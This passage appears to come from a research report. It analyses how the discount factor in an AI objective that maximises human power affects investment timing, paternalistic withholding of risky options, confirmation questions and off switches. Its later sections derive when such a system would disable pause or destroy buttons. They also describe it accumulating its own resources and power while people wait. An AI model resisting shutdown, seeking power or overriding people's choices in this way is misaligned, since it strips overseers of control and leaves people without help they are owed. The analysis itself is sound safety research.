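A gain of 30 bits multiplies the number of attainable goals by about a billion. With the curved value, the system would wait only about a quarter longer for it than for a gain of 3 bits.

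Curvature therefore limits how much present human power the AI system will trade for a promise of future power. Heitzig and Potham intended this limit, and their 2025 paper includes "Limit intertemporal power trading" among its desiderata.

The limit is stricter when η is higher or when the system can do more for people now. At γ_r = 0.99, the longest acceptable wait for an unlimited gain is 69 steps if η is 1 and helping now would add one bit. It falls to 29 steps if η is 2. If η stays at 1, it falls to 13 steps when helping would add three bits, but rises to 269 when helping would add only a tenth of a bit. Curvature therefore does little to stop the system from giving up small present benefits, even though these may add up to much of what people want from an assistant.

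### Choosing how long to wait

An AI system could often decide when to stop investing. Suppose each step of investment adds 0.1 bits to what the system can eventually hand over, and it hands over everything at once. After n steps, people permanently gain 0.1n bits.

With linear value, a wait of n steps is worth γ_r^n × 0.1n/(1 − γ_r). Waiting one more step increases this value as long as γ_r(n + 1) > n. The best wait is therefore about 1/(1 − γ_r) steps, which is the effective horizon. The speed of the gains doesn't affect the best wait, because doubling it doubles the value of every wait.

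With the curved value, let g be the gain per step, and write k for ηg ln 2 and d for −ln γ_r. The reduction in total cost is then proportional to:

e^(−dn) × (1 − e^(−kn))

Setting the derivative to zero gives:

k e^(−kn) = d (1 − e^(−kn))

The left side is the benefit of handing over slightly more power, and the right side is the loss from handing it over slightly later. The best wait is therefore:

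n = ln(1 + k/d) / k

In the example, k is about 0.069 when η is 1.

| γ_r | Best wait with linear value | Power handed over | Best wait with curved value | Power handed over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 steps | 1 bit | 7 steps | 0.7 bits |
| 0.99 | 100 steps | 10 bits | 30 steps | 3 bits |
| 0.999 | 1,000 steps | 100 bits | 61 steps | 6.1 bits |
| 0.999999 | 1,000,000 steps | 100,000 bits | 161 steps | 16.1 bits |

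The two kinds of system behave alike when they are impatient, but their behavior soon diverges as patience increases. Doubling the effective horizon of a very patient system adds only about ten steps to the wait under the curved value, the time it takes to gain one more bit, whereas it doubles the wait under linear value.

A designer who keeps η at 1 can therefore choose a γ_r very close to 1 without causing waits of thousands of steps. If a step is a year, though, most of today's adults would die before a 61-step wait ended. Faster gains (a higher g) would shorten the wait. At γ_r = 0.99, gains of 0.2 bits a year would cut it from 30 years to 19 and raise the power handed over at the end from 3 bits to 3.9.

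Because γ_r is constant, the best date stays the same as time passes: after ten of the 30 years, the calculation recommends 20 more.

However, the soft choice rule would probably make the system hand over the power early. Suppose it chooses afresh every year whether to continue, with γ_r = 0.99 and β_r = 5. By year 20, it could hand over two bits. Waiting ten more years would lower the total cost by only about a sixth, so even if the system expected to time the handover perfectly, the odds in favour of waiting would be just 2.5 to 1, leaving a 29 per cent chance that it hands over the power that year. This chance rises towards 50 per cent as year 30 approaches, so the system would almost certainly hand over the power before then. If it had to commit to a full schedule at the outset, it would be about 180 times as likely to choose the 30-year wait as immediate delivery, which is worth nothing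 at the outset. How often the system reconsiders can therefore affect the wait as much as γ_r does.

### When the future counts in full

As γ_r approaches 1, the best wait grows without limit for both kinds of value. At exactly 1 there is no best wait, because a later date is always better. If the system waits one more step, people lose at most one step of benefits and get a slightly better result at every step afterwards, forever. But if it always chooses the later date, people never receive anything, which is the worst result.

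Economists know this problem from the theory of saving. Rendall, in *Discounting and the Argument from Demandingness*, describes it as one of the standard arguments for discounting and, like Koopmans, calls it the "paradox of the indefinitely postponed splurge". The splurge never comes because reinvesting the resources could always do more good.

In Koopmans's growth model with weight on population size, a later splurge benefits more people as long as the population keeps growing. But postponement isn't beneficial in every model with equal weights. In *On the Concept of Optimal Economic Growth*, Koopmans also studied a model that adds up utility per head. According to *Study week on the econometric approach to development planning*, zero is the smallest discount rate for which that model has an optimal path, so none exists at negative rates, which give later generations more weight than earlier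 ones.

The system's choice depends on whether waiting longer keeps increasing human power. If the carpenter's project could never add more than five bits, it would reach that limit after 50 years, and even a system with γ_r = 1 would then have no reason to continue it. Some such limit seems very likely, because a gain of 100 bits would require about 10^30 times as many attainable goals, and the physical world may not offer that many.

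*Limited factors and why optimal growth has led to destruction* (2025) finds the same pattern in a model of an economy with limited resources. A planner acting for highly patient people puts investment ahead of consumption until capital reaches its maximum, which takes a finite time. After this wait, people benefit from consumption that stays constant indefinitely.

The system also stops waiting at some point if the future is finite. Suppose the world lasts 1,000 steps and all of them count equally. With linear value, the system would invest for the first 500 steps and hand over its gains for the last 500. With the curved value and η = 1, it would start handing them over after about 60. In a world of 100 steps, it would wait 50 steps with linear value and 26 with the curved value. The length of the modelled period thus partly replaces γ_r, so a designer who refuses to discount still has to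 justify where the model ends. If value were linear, doubling that period for computational reasons would double the wait.

### Patient philanthropy

Philanthropists face a similar choice, because they can give money away now or invest it and give away more later. Trammell (2024), in *Dynamic public good provision under time preference heterogeneity*, analyses this choice mathematically. He starts with a single spender who has a fixed budget, earns a constant interest rate r and can spend any amount at any time. If d is the rate of pure time preference and θ the curvature of the value of spending, the best share of the budget to spend each year is:

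[d + (θ − 1)r] / θ

With an interest rate of 5 per cent, this gives:

| Curvature θ | No time preference | d = 1% | d = 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | No best plan | No best plan | 1% |
| 1 | No best plan | 1% | 3% |
| 2 | 2.5% | 3% | 4% |

"No best plan" means the postponement problem recurs. Spending a smaller positive share is always better than spending a larger one, but spending nothing is worst. If curvature is above 1 and the interest rate is positive, a best plan exists even with no time preference.

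This result carries over to human power if the number of goals a person can attain is proportional to the resources the system releases to them. Trammell's θ then equals 1 + η for one person with ξ = 1. At η = 1 and an interest rate of 5 per cent, a system with no time preference would release 2.5 per cent of its resources every year, starting immediately. The amount released would grow by 2.5 per cent a year. If value were linear in bits, θ would be 1, and the same system would have no best plan.

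So even at γ_r = 1 and with no limit on growth, a system with positive η need not postpone its help forever. The system in the earlier model waits forever partly because it has to hand over everything at once. A designer who worries about postponement could therefore do more by letting the system release its gains gradually than by lowering γ_r. Gradual release is possible for projects such as a training programme, which can help its first students long before it is complete, but not for those such as a vaccine, which protects nobody until it is finished.

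Trammell mainly studies what happens when two funders with different degrees of patience support the same public good. In the equilibrium he considers simplest, the impatient funder pays for everything until its money runs out, and the patient funder spends nothing until then. The game has many equilibria, but this is the only one that resembles behaviour over a long but finite period.

For example, suppose the interest rate is 5 per cent, the curvature is 2, and an impatient funder has a time preference of 3 per cent while a patient one has none. By Trammell's formulas, the patient funder waits 19 years before spending if the two have equal budgets, and 61 years if the impatient funder has nine tenths of the money. If the patient funder were the only one, it would spend 2.5 per cent of its budget in the first year.

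The impatient funder also gains by moving first. If both funders had equal budgets and had to fix their plans at the same time, the switch would come after about 24 years. The impatient funder spends its money faster because it knows the other will take over whenever it stops.

Several AI systems trying to raise the same people's power would be in a similar position. A patient system might only invest and leave present assistance to commercial assistants, even though it would have helped people now if it had been the only system. In Trammell's model, even a slight difference in patience has this effect. A designer therefore can't predict how a given γ_r will affect a system's behaviour without knowing what the other systems are doing. However, the comparison assumes that one system's help can replace another's, which is less plausible for specialised systems than for money.

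One response would be to require the system to give a minimum amount of help every year. A bill introduced in the United States in 2021 would have set a similar rule for donor-advised funds, which hold money that donors have set aside for later giving, by forcing them to pay it out faster. These funds held almost $150 billion, according to figures Trammell cites.

Trammell argues that such rules can be very costly for a patient funder. In the single-funder example with a curvature of 2, making a funder with no time preference spend as if its rate were 3 per cent would be as bad for it as losing 36 per cent of its budget. If impatient funders control almost all the money for the same cause, the loss approaches the patient funder's entire budget. These estimates assume that the funder has the right time preference and can rely on the interest rate. A designer who doubts an AI system's forecasts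 might reasonably accept a large calculated loss in exchange for help that people are certain to receive.

Waiting can also make a gift useless. 80,000 Hours' *Phil Trammell on how becoming a ‘patient philanthropist’ might allow you to do far more good* gives two ways this might happen: humanity could destroy itself before the money is spent, or people could become so rich that the money no longer does much good. For an AI system concerned with power, the hazard rate and η already cover these two cases, so neither is a reason for a higher rate of pure time preference.

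### What happens at the extremes

At γ_r = 0, the system counts only the power people have immediately after it acts. It would never invest in the model, however large the later gain, and it would also ignore harm that its help causes later.

Suppose helping the carpenter adds one bit to her power for five years, but she loses so much skill in that time that her power then stays one bit below its starting level. With η = 1, the penalty is c/2 a year for five years and 2c a year afterwards, compared with c a year if the system leaves her alone. Helping scores better when γ_r^5 is below 1/3, or γ_r below about 0.80. At higher values of γ_r, the system would leave her alone. At γ_r = 0, it would help no matter how large the later loss.

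The discount factor on goals, γ_h, only partly corrects this. If the carpenter wants to build a boat over the next six years but would lose the skill before finishing it, that goal already contributes less to her power today. But a chair she could make this year counts in full, even if she will never be able to make one again.

Impatience can also run down resources that people share. In *Limited factors and why optimal growth has led to destruction*, capital and consumption decline over time once impatience passes one threshold. Past a higher one, investment stops, and capital and output fall quickly. An AI system with γ_r = 0 would likewise have no reason to maintain the tools, institutions or natural resources that people's later power depends on.

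When γ_r is close to 1, the system has an incentive to spend a long time gathering resources that will help it increase human power later, such as money, computing capacity or knowledge. During that time, its own capabilities grow while people's do not. Heitzig and Potham call one version of this "inadvertent power seeking". In their example, an AI system does research and shares its findings with a person, but only the system can understand some of them, so it gains more power than the person it was meant to help.

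They add that it is debatable whether this is a problem, as long as the system's power grows together with human power and does not reduce it. This defence is much weaker during a long investment. In the model with γ_r = 0.999 and linear value, the system accumulates capabilities for 1,000 steps while people gain nothing. During that time, an observer could not tell from people's power whether the system intended to help them later.

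### Errors, consent and gains that never arrive

The model assumes that investments always succeed. If an investment succeeds only with probability q and otherwise adds nothing, its expected benefit shrinks by the factor q. The system should then invest only if:

γ_r^n × q > (1 − 2^(−ηa)) / (1 − 2^(−ηb))

At γ_r = 0.99, with a ten-year wait and η = 1, the carpenter's project needs at least a 63 per cent chance of success to beat one bit of help now. If the gain were 30 bits instead of three, the project would still need a 55 per cent chance. At this η, no project with less than an even chance of success could beat one bit of certain help now, whatever γ_r is. With linear value, the required chances would be 37 per cent for three bits and 3.7 per cent for 30. Curvature therefore protects people from losing help now to projects with large but unlikely gains, as well as to those with distant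 ones.

This protection works only if the system estimates q honestly and accurately. Heitzig and Potham warn that training could produce "convenient" but inaccurate world models, leading to "wishful thinking". Long investments are especially vulnerable to such errors because the system may wait years for a result that could correct its forecast. If it compares many possible projects, it will also tend to pick one whose benefits it has overestimated.

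Repeated delays are another danger. Suppose the carpenter's project is always ten years from completion. Each year, the system compares helping now with waiting ten more years, ignoring the years already lost, and if γ_r is above 0.946, it chooses to wait. People could therefore wait forever even at an ordinary discount rate, which has none of the mathematical difficulties of γ_r = 1. A system that learned from missed deadlines would eventually lower its estimate of q, but a designer may prefer to set a date after which the project must stop.

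The model also leaves out whether people agree to wait. Arrow's argument from sacrifice is about how much present people would have to give up, but an AI system that withholds even a little help for someone's own good is making a decision that may be that person's to make.

According to *Two arguments against patient philanthropy*, a donor who invests money to give later needs a good reason to make poor people wait if they would rather spend it today. The recipients could invest the money themselves if they thought waiting worthwhile. If a donor gave them $10 billion now and they invested it at 7 per cent a year, they and their heirs would have $8.68 trillion in 2126.

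The argument applies fairly well to the carpenter. The system could explain both plans to her and let her choose between help now and a better workshop in ten years. The argument applies less well to investments that no individual could make alone, such as a new vaccine or a public institution. It also doesn't establish what present people owe to those not yet born. If today's recipients spend everything, later people have had no say in that decision either.

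Finally, the gain might not reach everyone who waited for it. In the model, everyone's power rises together, but a new technology might be available only to those who own it. Suppose two people have one bit of power each, with η = ξ = 1. Giving both of them one more bit now halves the penalty at every step. An investment that gives one person unlimited power and leaves the other at one bit also halves the penalty, but only after the wait. The system would therefore choose to help now at every γ_r below 1. Heitzig and Potham's formula thus counts strongly against investments that benefit only a few, provided that the world model correctly predicts who will benefit.

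### A floor instead of a target

Heitzig and Potham's permissibility constraint could also replace maximisation. The system would help its current principal, the person it works for, as long as long-term power stayed at least as high as it would be if people kept their present power forever. In the model, the constraint would allow both helping and investing, so the principal could choose between them. Above γ_r = 0.80, it would rule out the kind of help that leaves the carpenter worse off after five years. However, it would not prevent endless postponement, because people who wait forever keep exactly the power they have now.

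## How patience changes confirmation, harmful options and the off switch

The carpenter loses some years of help by waiting for a better workshop, but she can usually change her mind along the way. Some actions, however, take power away permanently. Heitzig and Potham use small models to study three decisions where this can happen: whether to give someone a dangerous option, whether to ask before obeying an order, and whether to leave an off switch working. They calculate most results at a single discount factor. The results below for other values follow from their formulas, with η = ξ = ρ = 1.

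### A pill that causes a permanent coma

In the 2025 paper, Heitzig and Potham imagine a pill that puts whoever takes it into a permanent coma. At each step, the AI system decides whether one person may have it. While awake, the person can attain x goals. The pill adds one more goal, entering the coma, which contributes v to the sum over goals. Here v is the person's capability to attain that goal, raised to the power ζ, so it lies between 0 and 1.

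The person takes the pill with probability p at each step they have it. In the coma they can attain only one goal, staying alive, so the disempowerment cost is 1 at every later step.

Letting the person have the pill for one step has two effects:

- The extra option lowers the cost of that step from 1/x to 1/(x + v), a saving of about v/x².
- With probability p, the cost rises from 1/x to 1 at every step from the next one on. For large x, the discounted total of this loss is about γ_r/(1 − γ_r).

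The system should therefore offer the pill only if:

p < ((1 − γ_r)/γ_r) × v/x²

Heitzig and Potham reach the same limit by comparing a system that always offers the pill with one that never does. The table assumes 100 ordinary goals and v = 1, the highest possible value.

| γ_r | (1 − γ_r)/γ_r | Highest acceptable chance of use per step |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 0.9 | 0.11 | 1 in 90,000 |
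| 0.99 | 0.0101 | 1 in 990,000 |

At γ_r = 0, the system would offer the pill even to someone certain to take it. Near γ_r = 1, the highest acceptable chance per year that someone takes it is roughly the yearly discount rate times v/x². At the Stern Review's rate of 0.1 per cent, that is 1 in 10 million.

The model leaves p open, but elsewhere in the 2025 paper the system treats all possible goals as equally likely at every step. Someone with 100 ordinary goals who reliably did what they wanted would then take the pill about once in 101 steps. At that rate, the system would offer the pill only if γ_r were below 0.01, so almost any weight on later power would keep it locked away.

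The system would apply a similar test to ordinary tools. Suppose a new saw would double the number of goals the carpenter could achieve from 100 to 200 but might cause an accident that left her in a coma. At γ_r = 0.99 per year, the system would let her have the saw only if the yearly risk were below about 1 in 19,600. If the risk were above 1 in 9,800, it would withhold even a tool that gave her unlimited options.

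These limits apply to a system that always picks the better action. With β_r = 5 and γ_r = 0.99, a system that made a new decision at every step would offer the pill almost half the time, even if the chance of use were 1 in 10,000, which is about a hundred times the limit. This happens because one step of exposure changes the expected total by less than 1 per cent.

### Protection or paternalism

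Withholding the pill could be protection or paternalism, depending on why the person would take it, but the formula doesn't account for the reason. Heitzig and Potham write that the system will provide the pill only if the person is "sufficiently rational". But p includes deliberate use as well as accidents, so the system is less likely to give the pill to a perfectly rational person who might choose the coma than to a clumsy person who would almost never take it.

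Philosophers distinguish soft paternalism, which prevents choices people make by mistake or without understanding them, from hard paternalism, which overrides informed choices. The model produces both kinds, and a higher γ_r makes them stricter.

The best defence of the strict version is that people's goals change, which is one of Heitzig and Potham's reasons for not trying to learn them. Someone who wants the coma today might have wanted something else next year, and the coma removes that later choice. This justifies giving some weight to the person's later power, but not any particular amount. The moral case for a γ_r near 1 was mainly about other people's later power. A designer who accepts that case and uses a single discount factor imposes the same patience on people's decisions about risks to themselves. The acceptable chance of use is eleven times as high at a γ_r of 0.9 as at 0.99,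 and a person might reasonably prefer the looser standard for their own life. Heitzig and Potham's variant with a separate factor for each person could allow this.

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves that corrigibility, the property of staying responsive to human intervention, is logically independent of net human benefit, so a system can have either without the other. For example, a system that refuses to give an insistent person the pill may well raise that person's expected power without being responsive to them.

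The limit also depends on how much power people have. At γ_r = 0.99, the system accepts a chance of about 1 in 990,000 for a person with 100 goals but about 1 in 300 for a person with two. Because of the curvature of the cost, it would give dangerous options most readily to people with little else to choose from. This is hard to defend as a policy on self-harm, because these people may also be the most likely to use the pill.

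The 2026 paper discusses self-harm only informally and leaves out the pill. It adds that the system would be even less willing to provide the means to harm others, because it is averse to unequal power.

### Asking before obeying

Asking for confirmation can filter out accidents without overriding deliberate choices. If someone orders the pill by accident 1 per cent of the time, and the slips are independent, three accidental orders in a row will happen about once in a million attempts.

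In Heitzig and Potham's confirmation model, one person wants the system to do either A or B. The system first commits to a number k. It will act once the person has given the same order k times in one round, so it asks for confirmation k − 1 times. Each order takes one step, and the person gives the wrong one with probability ε. A round leads to the right action with probability (1 − ε)^k and to the wrong one with probability ε^k. Otherwise, with probability q_k, the orders don't all match and a new round begins.

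The two papers calculate the person's capability to get the right action differently:

2025: C = (1 − ε)^k / (1 − γ_h^k q_k)

2026: C = γ_h^k (1 − ε)^k / (1 − γ_h^k q_k)

The 2025 formula discounts only the time lost in failed rounds, so it applies no discount for a successful round, however many questions that round contains. The 2026 formula also discounts the successful round, which fits the definition of capability better because that definition discounts a goal for every step before the person attains it. The table shows the results for γ_h = 0.99 and an error rate of 10 per cent.

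| Times the system asks back | Capability, 2025 formula | Capability, 2026 formula |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.900 | 0.891 |
| 1 | 0.984 | 0.964 |
| 2 | 0.988 | 0.958 |
| 3 | 0.980 | 0.941 |

With γ_r = 0, the system maximises this capability. It therefore asks back twice in the 2025 paper and once in the 2026 paper.

The 2025 paper also has a rule for people who hardly ever make mistakes. At γ_h = 0.99, this rule implies that the system needs about 100 orders before it acts. This appears to be an algebra error, since the paper's own formula gives two orders.

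In the 2026 version, the number of questions the system asks first rises with the person's error rate and then falls. The system obeys at once if the person errs 1 per cent of the time, asks for confirmation twice at 20 per cent and once at 48 per cent. The number falls because, as Heitzig and Potham explain, people who make many mistakes also often fail to confirm a correct order. The system asks a more patient person more questions. At the original error rate of 10 per cent, it asks none at γ_h = 0.9 and two at 0.999.

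All these figures exclude power after the first step. The 2025 paper claims that a γ_r above zero adds confirmations, because delaying an action leaves the person with a choice for longer, but it gives no derivation. Whether this is true depends on what happens after the action.

Once the system has done A, the person can no longer get B, so only one goal is achievable and the penalty is 1. While the system is still asking, the penalty is about 0.54 if it asks once. If the state after the action counts at every later step, each question delays the higher penalty. If we assume the person's power stays constant while the system asks, the best number of questions rises from one at γ_r = 0 to about three at 0.5, five at 0.9 and seven at 0.99.

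The claim is right under that assumption, but the outcome may not be good for the person. With seven questions, the person has about 0.49 bits of power while waiting, compared with 0.89 bits with one question. The patient system accepts this loss because it predicts that the choice will disappear once it obeys.

In the 2026 paper's finite setting, however, the history ends with the action, which favours stopping early. A more patient system then skips the confirmation, and at γ_r = 0.9 it obeys at once. If the action were easy to undo, the person could still choose between A and B afterwards, so patience would give the system no reason to delay.

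A trial with people suggests that some checks are worthwhile even without concern for later power. In *When Should Users Check?*, Weitekamp and MacLellan (2025) modelled how often an agent should stop for confirmation during a long task if the aim is to save the user's time. In their trial, 48 participants monitored AI agents and repaired the agents' mistakes. Checks during the task cut completion time by 13.54 per cent compared with a single check at the end, and 81 per cent of participants preferred them. These checks caught the agent's errors, whereas Heitzig and Potham's model is about the person's errors. Both calculations weigh the loss from a mistake against the time a question takes, though, and both can favour some questions even when γ_r is zero.

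### Pause and destroy buttons

An off switch is harder for such a system to accept, because people lose the system's help when they use the switch. In Heitzig and Potham's model, one person can attain y goals while the system is running but only x while it is paused or after it is destroyed, a loss of d = y − x options. Working pause and destroy buttons add one option each. At each step, the person pauses the system with probability p and permanently destroys it with probability q, if the buttons allow this.

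The system can disable both buttons, enable only the pause button, or enable both. Solving the Markov chain, which is the set of states and the probabilities of moving between them, gives these expected discounted costs:

- Both disabled: (1/y) / (1 − γ_r)
- Pause only: [(1 − γ_r p)/(y + 1) + γ_r p/(x + 1)] / (1 − γ_r)
- Both enabled: [(1 − γ_r p)/(y + 2) + γ_r p/(x + 2) + γ_r q/((1 − γ_r)x)] / (1 − γ_r(1 − q))

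Here x and y are numbers of options, as the 2025 paper states. The 2026 paper calls them individual power, which it measures in bits, but its equations work only for counts. Losing ten options out of 100 is a modest setback, while losing ten bits would leave the person with about a thousandth of their options.

For large x and y, the system prefers a working pause button to no pause button if p is below 1/(γ_r d). It prefers to enable the destroy button as well if q is below (1 − γ_r)/(γ_r(1 + d(1 − γ_r p))). The table uses d = 10 and, for the destroy button, a 5 per cent chance of pausing.

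| γ_r | Highest chance of pausing | Highest chance of destruction |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 20% | 9.3% |
| 0.9 | 11.1% | 1.05% |
| 0.99 | 10.1% | 0.096% |
| 0.999 | 10.0% | 0.0095% |

The system therefore enables the pause button at every value in the table. Above γ_r = 0.9, more patience barely changes the limit on pausing, while the limit on destruction falls about tenfold with each row. The exact solution for x = 90 and y = 100 gives slightly lower limits at γ_r = 0.99, 9.2 per cent for pausing and 0.086 per cent for destruction. This supports Heitzig and Potham's conclusion that for most parameter values the system will let people pause it but not destroy it.

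The two papers disagree about when the system would disable both buttons. According to the 2025 paper, it does so when x is below a threshold, and that threshold rises as γ_r falls, so an impatient system would be more likely to disable both. For γ_r = 0.99, p = q = 0.01 and y = 100, the paper puts the threshold at about one option. But its equation leaves out the chance that the person destroys the system while it is running and counts only destruction during a pause. With the missing term restored, the threshold is:

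x = (γ_r p y² − 1) / (1 + γ_r p y)

This gives about 33 options at γ_r = 0.5, 47 at 0.9 and 49 at 0.99. More patience therefore makes the system slightly more likely to disable both buttons, which is the opposite of the 2025 claim. Under the corrected threshold, such resistance could also arise in much more ordinary situations. With a 1 per cent chance of pausing, a system that had doubled someone's options from 49 to 98 would already be close to blocking the pause button.

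*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) restates a theorem by Elliott Thornley that explains why a system tends either to prevent its own shutdown or to cause it. The theorem covers agents that have transitive preferences and care only about the resulting prospects, not about whether anyone has tampered with the button. If such an agent prefers some prospect it expects with the button unpressed to one with the button pressed, it will reliably prevent the press. If it has the opposite preference, it will press the button itself.

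Heitzig and Potham's system does not meet the theorem's conditions, because it values a working button as an option for the person. But that value is small, since adding one option to 100 lowers the cost by only about 1 per cent. At γ_r = 0.99, β_r = 5 and a 5 per cent chance of pausing, the odds in favour of enabling the pause button are only 1.02 to 1. Heitzig and Potham avoid this problem by assuming in this model that the system always picks the best action.

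### How long a pause lasts

The pause button seems insensitive to patience partly because pauses in the model are very short. The probability that the system is paused at the next step is p, whether or not it is paused now. With p at 5 per cent, a paused system therefore has a 95 per cent chance of running again one step later.

If people instead end a pause with probability u at each step, the limit for large x and y becomes:

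p < ((1 − γ_r)/γ_r + u) / (d − 1)

| Average length of a pause | Limit at γ_r = 0.5 | Limit at γ_r = 0.9 | Limit at γ_r = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 step | 22% | 12% | 11% |
| 10 steps | 12% | 2.3% | 1.2% |
| 100 steps | 11% | 1.3% | 0.22% |
| Permanent | 11% | 1.2% | 0.11% |

The discount rate matters most when an action is irreversible. Raising γ_r from 0.9 to 0.99 hardly affects the limit for a one-step pause but divides the limit for a permanent one by eleven, the same factor as for the coma pill. A long pause for a safety investigation falls between these two cases. With a 5 per cent chance of a ten-step pause, the system would leave the button working at γ_r = 0.5 and disable it at 0.9.

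A designer who sets γ_r close to 1 to be fair to later generations also makes the system less willing to let anyone shut it down permanently. At a discount rate of 0.1 per cent a year, the system would disable a destroy button that had even a 1 in 10,000 chance of being used each year.

Part of this resistance comes from the assumption that the system always helps. People would be most likely to destroy it after it had started doing harm, but in the model the probability q that they destroy it is the same however well it works. Suppose instead that each year the system has a small probability m of turning harmful and permanently reducing the person's options from 100 to 50. A destroy button that the system can't disable would let the person get back to 90 options at once. They might also destroy a working system by mistake, with probability q, and drop from 100 options to 90.

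The button prevents a loss of 1/50 − 1/90 a year, which is eight times the loss of 1/90 − 1/100 a year from a mistaken press. It therefore lowers the expected loss whenever q is no more than eight times m, at every γ_r above zero. Greater patience no longer makes the button less worthwhile, because keeping a harmful system is now as permanent as destroying a good one.

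## Evidence from simulated agents, trials with people and deployed assistants

Worked models show what a discount factor implies if their assumptions hold, but not whether a system can learn to act on an objective that uses it, or whether help today reduces people's control later. The evidence on those two questions comes from agents in small simulated worlds, trials that compare people with and without AI help, and records of how people use assistants. None of these studies varies the discount factor γ_r in a system whose objective is human power.

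### A robot, a key and a locked door

Heitzig and Potham's 2025 gridworld has one robot and one person. The person wants to reach a square behind a locked door that they can't open. The robot doesn't know which square that is, so it treats every open square as a possible goal. It is rewarded only for the person's power, not for whether they reach their goal.

The robot learned by Q-learning, a method that keeps a table of how good each action seems in each situation and updates it after every move. It first learned how a person with each possible goal would behave, then learned its own policy. Heitzig and Potham trained it five times with different random seeds, with γ_r and γ_h both at 0.99, and raised β_r from 1 to 5 during each run so that the robot explored more at the start. In all five runs, it learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and then move out of the way so that the person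 could pass.

The experiment shows that the objective can produce a helpful multi-step plan, at least in a world small enough for tabular methods. It provides very little evidence about γ_r. The main text reports no runs with other values and leaves the effects of the parameters to future research. Fetching the key also takes nothing away from the person, so the robot never has to choose between helping them now and investing in their future power.

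Under the 2026 formula, the robot might have had a reason to fetch the key even at γ_r = 0, because γ_h already gives the squares behind the door some weight in the person's present power. Since both factors were 0.99, the runs can't separate their effects.

A better test would give the robot two tasks but only enough time for one. Suppose it could open a side room at once, which adds one bit, or spend 20 moves fetching a key that adds three bits. With η = 1.1, the break-even formula for waiting scores fetching the key higher only if γ_r is above about 0.974. A robot that always picked the higher-scoring plan should fetch the key when γ_r is 0.99 and open the side room when it is 0.95. Heitzig and Potham (2026) leave empirical validation and scalable estimation of their metrics to a companion paper.

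### Assistants trained to leave people more options

Ellis and colleagues worked with something much closer to a real product, a coding assistant that they trained to stop at a programmer's real decisions. During training, they cut a human-written program at a random point and used a simple rule to set how much of the rest the assistant should write. The rule multiplies the probabilities that another language model gives to successive pieces of text and stops before the product falls below a threshold. With a threshold of 1/16, for example, the assistant would write 26 pieces if each had a probability of 90 per cent, but fewer than four if each had 50 per cent.

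In a simulation where a language model played the programmer, the new assistant raised the programmer's success rate on difficult problems by an average of 192 per cent compared with an assistant that had ordinary fine-tuning. In a study by Ellis and colleagues with 18 people, participants preferred the new assistant to a strong baseline 78 per cent of the time. Participants accepted its suggestions 31 per cent more often and later deleted 26 per cent fewer of the characters they had accepted.

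The training rule has no discount factor on later power, and its horizon ends at the programmer's next real decision. If programmers make only those decisions, they could become more skilled because they practise the difficult part, or less skilled because they stop practising the rest. The reported results cover only preferences and what happened to suggestions, so they don't show which of these happens.

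Yang, Cakmak and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *When Empowerment Disempowers*, built a set of gridworlds with several people and an assistant that maximises the empowerment of just one, and found that the assistant can significantly reduce another person's influence and rewards. The people in these gridworlds are present at the same time, but a system with a low γ_r could plausibly treat later people the same way, because harm to them would barely affect its score.

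In *Scaling Empowered Agents*, Ji, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained agents to maximise their own empowerment by reaching states from which they could carry out many skills. The agents gathered resources, changed their environment and, in the survival game Crafter, built a house, although no task required it. A patient system that accumulates resources to help people later might learn similar behaviour. But these agents increased their own options, so the experiments can't show whether such a system would ever pass the benefits on to people.

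### Discounted empowerment

*Information-Theoretic Policy Pre-Training with Empowerment* (Schneider, Krug and colleagues, 2025) introduced "discounted empowerment" to solve a problem in training. Over a long enough horizon, an agent can reach almost every place from almost anywhere, so every state has about the same empowerment and the agent has no reason to prefer one to another. Despite its name, the term does not mean human power with a discount factor.

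In a deterministic world with 64 squares, an agent's empowerment over n steps is the logarithm of the number of squares it can reach. From a corridor it can reach three squares in one step, which gives 1.6 bits of empowerment, and from a junction it can reach five, which gives 2.3 bits. If the agent can reach every square within 32 steps from either place, its empowerment over that horizon is 6 bits in both.

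Schneider and colleagues add up empowerment over all horizons, from shortest to longest, with weights 1, λ, λ² and so on. The sum still favours the junction, and the designer doesn't have to pick a single horizon. They used this sum as the reward for pre-training agents in a gridworld, and report that agents pre-trained with long horizons later learned specific tasks with less data.

Unlike γ_r, λ applies to the agent's own control rather than a person's. It weights different look-ahead lengths when the agent assesses one state at one moment, whereas γ_r weights power at one date relative to power at another. An agent trained on discounted empowerment also needs an ordinary discount factor to add up its rewards over time, and Schneider and colleagues stress that this factor and λ are not equivalent. In Heitzig and Potham's objective, the nearest counterpart to λ is γ_h, which also gives less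 weight to things that take longer to reach from the present state.

Designers choose a low λ because it gives the agent a useful training signal, not because they think later control matters less.

### Discounting to make learning stable

Even the ordinary discount factor often serves a technical purpose. In *Hierarchical Behaviour Spaces*, Matthews, Kanervisto and colleagues (2026) trained agents on NetHack, a dungeon game that takes successful human players 10,000 to 100,000 turns to win, and rewarded them for revealing new parts of the map. With PPO, a widely used learning algorithm, performance improved steadily as the discount factor rose to 0.9995, but collapsed above that value.

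Matthews and colleagues think noise is the likely cause. To evaluate a move, the algorithm estimates the total reward that follows it. At a discount factor of 0.9995, the effective horizon is 2,000 steps, so the estimate depends on thousands of later events, many of which result from chance or the agent's other choices. With a longer horizon, this noise can hide the effect of the move itself.

A newly revealed room is worth no less if the agent finds it later. The designers' aim stays the same whatever discount factor the algorithm uses, and the best factor for training is the one that produces the best player. But the choice of γ_r for human power is a value judgement. The experiment does not help with that judgement, but it suggests that a learning algorithm may not work well with the factor a designer considers right.

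The table shows what a limit of 0.9995 would mean for human power. The true limit would depend on the task and the algorithm.

| Length of a step | Yearly discount rate at 0.9995 | Half-life |
|---|---|---|
| One hour | 438% | 58 days |
| One day | 18% | 3.8 years |
| One week | 2.6% | 27 years |
| One month | 0.6% | 115 years |

With daily steps, a designer who wanted the Stern Review's rate of 0.1 per cent a year would need an effective horizon of about 365,000 steps, more than 180 times the horizon at which PPO did best. If the designer instead accepted PPO's best discount factor, 0.9995 per step, power in 20 years would count for less than 3 per cent as much as power today. That weighting would have been chosen for training performance rather than on ethical grounds.

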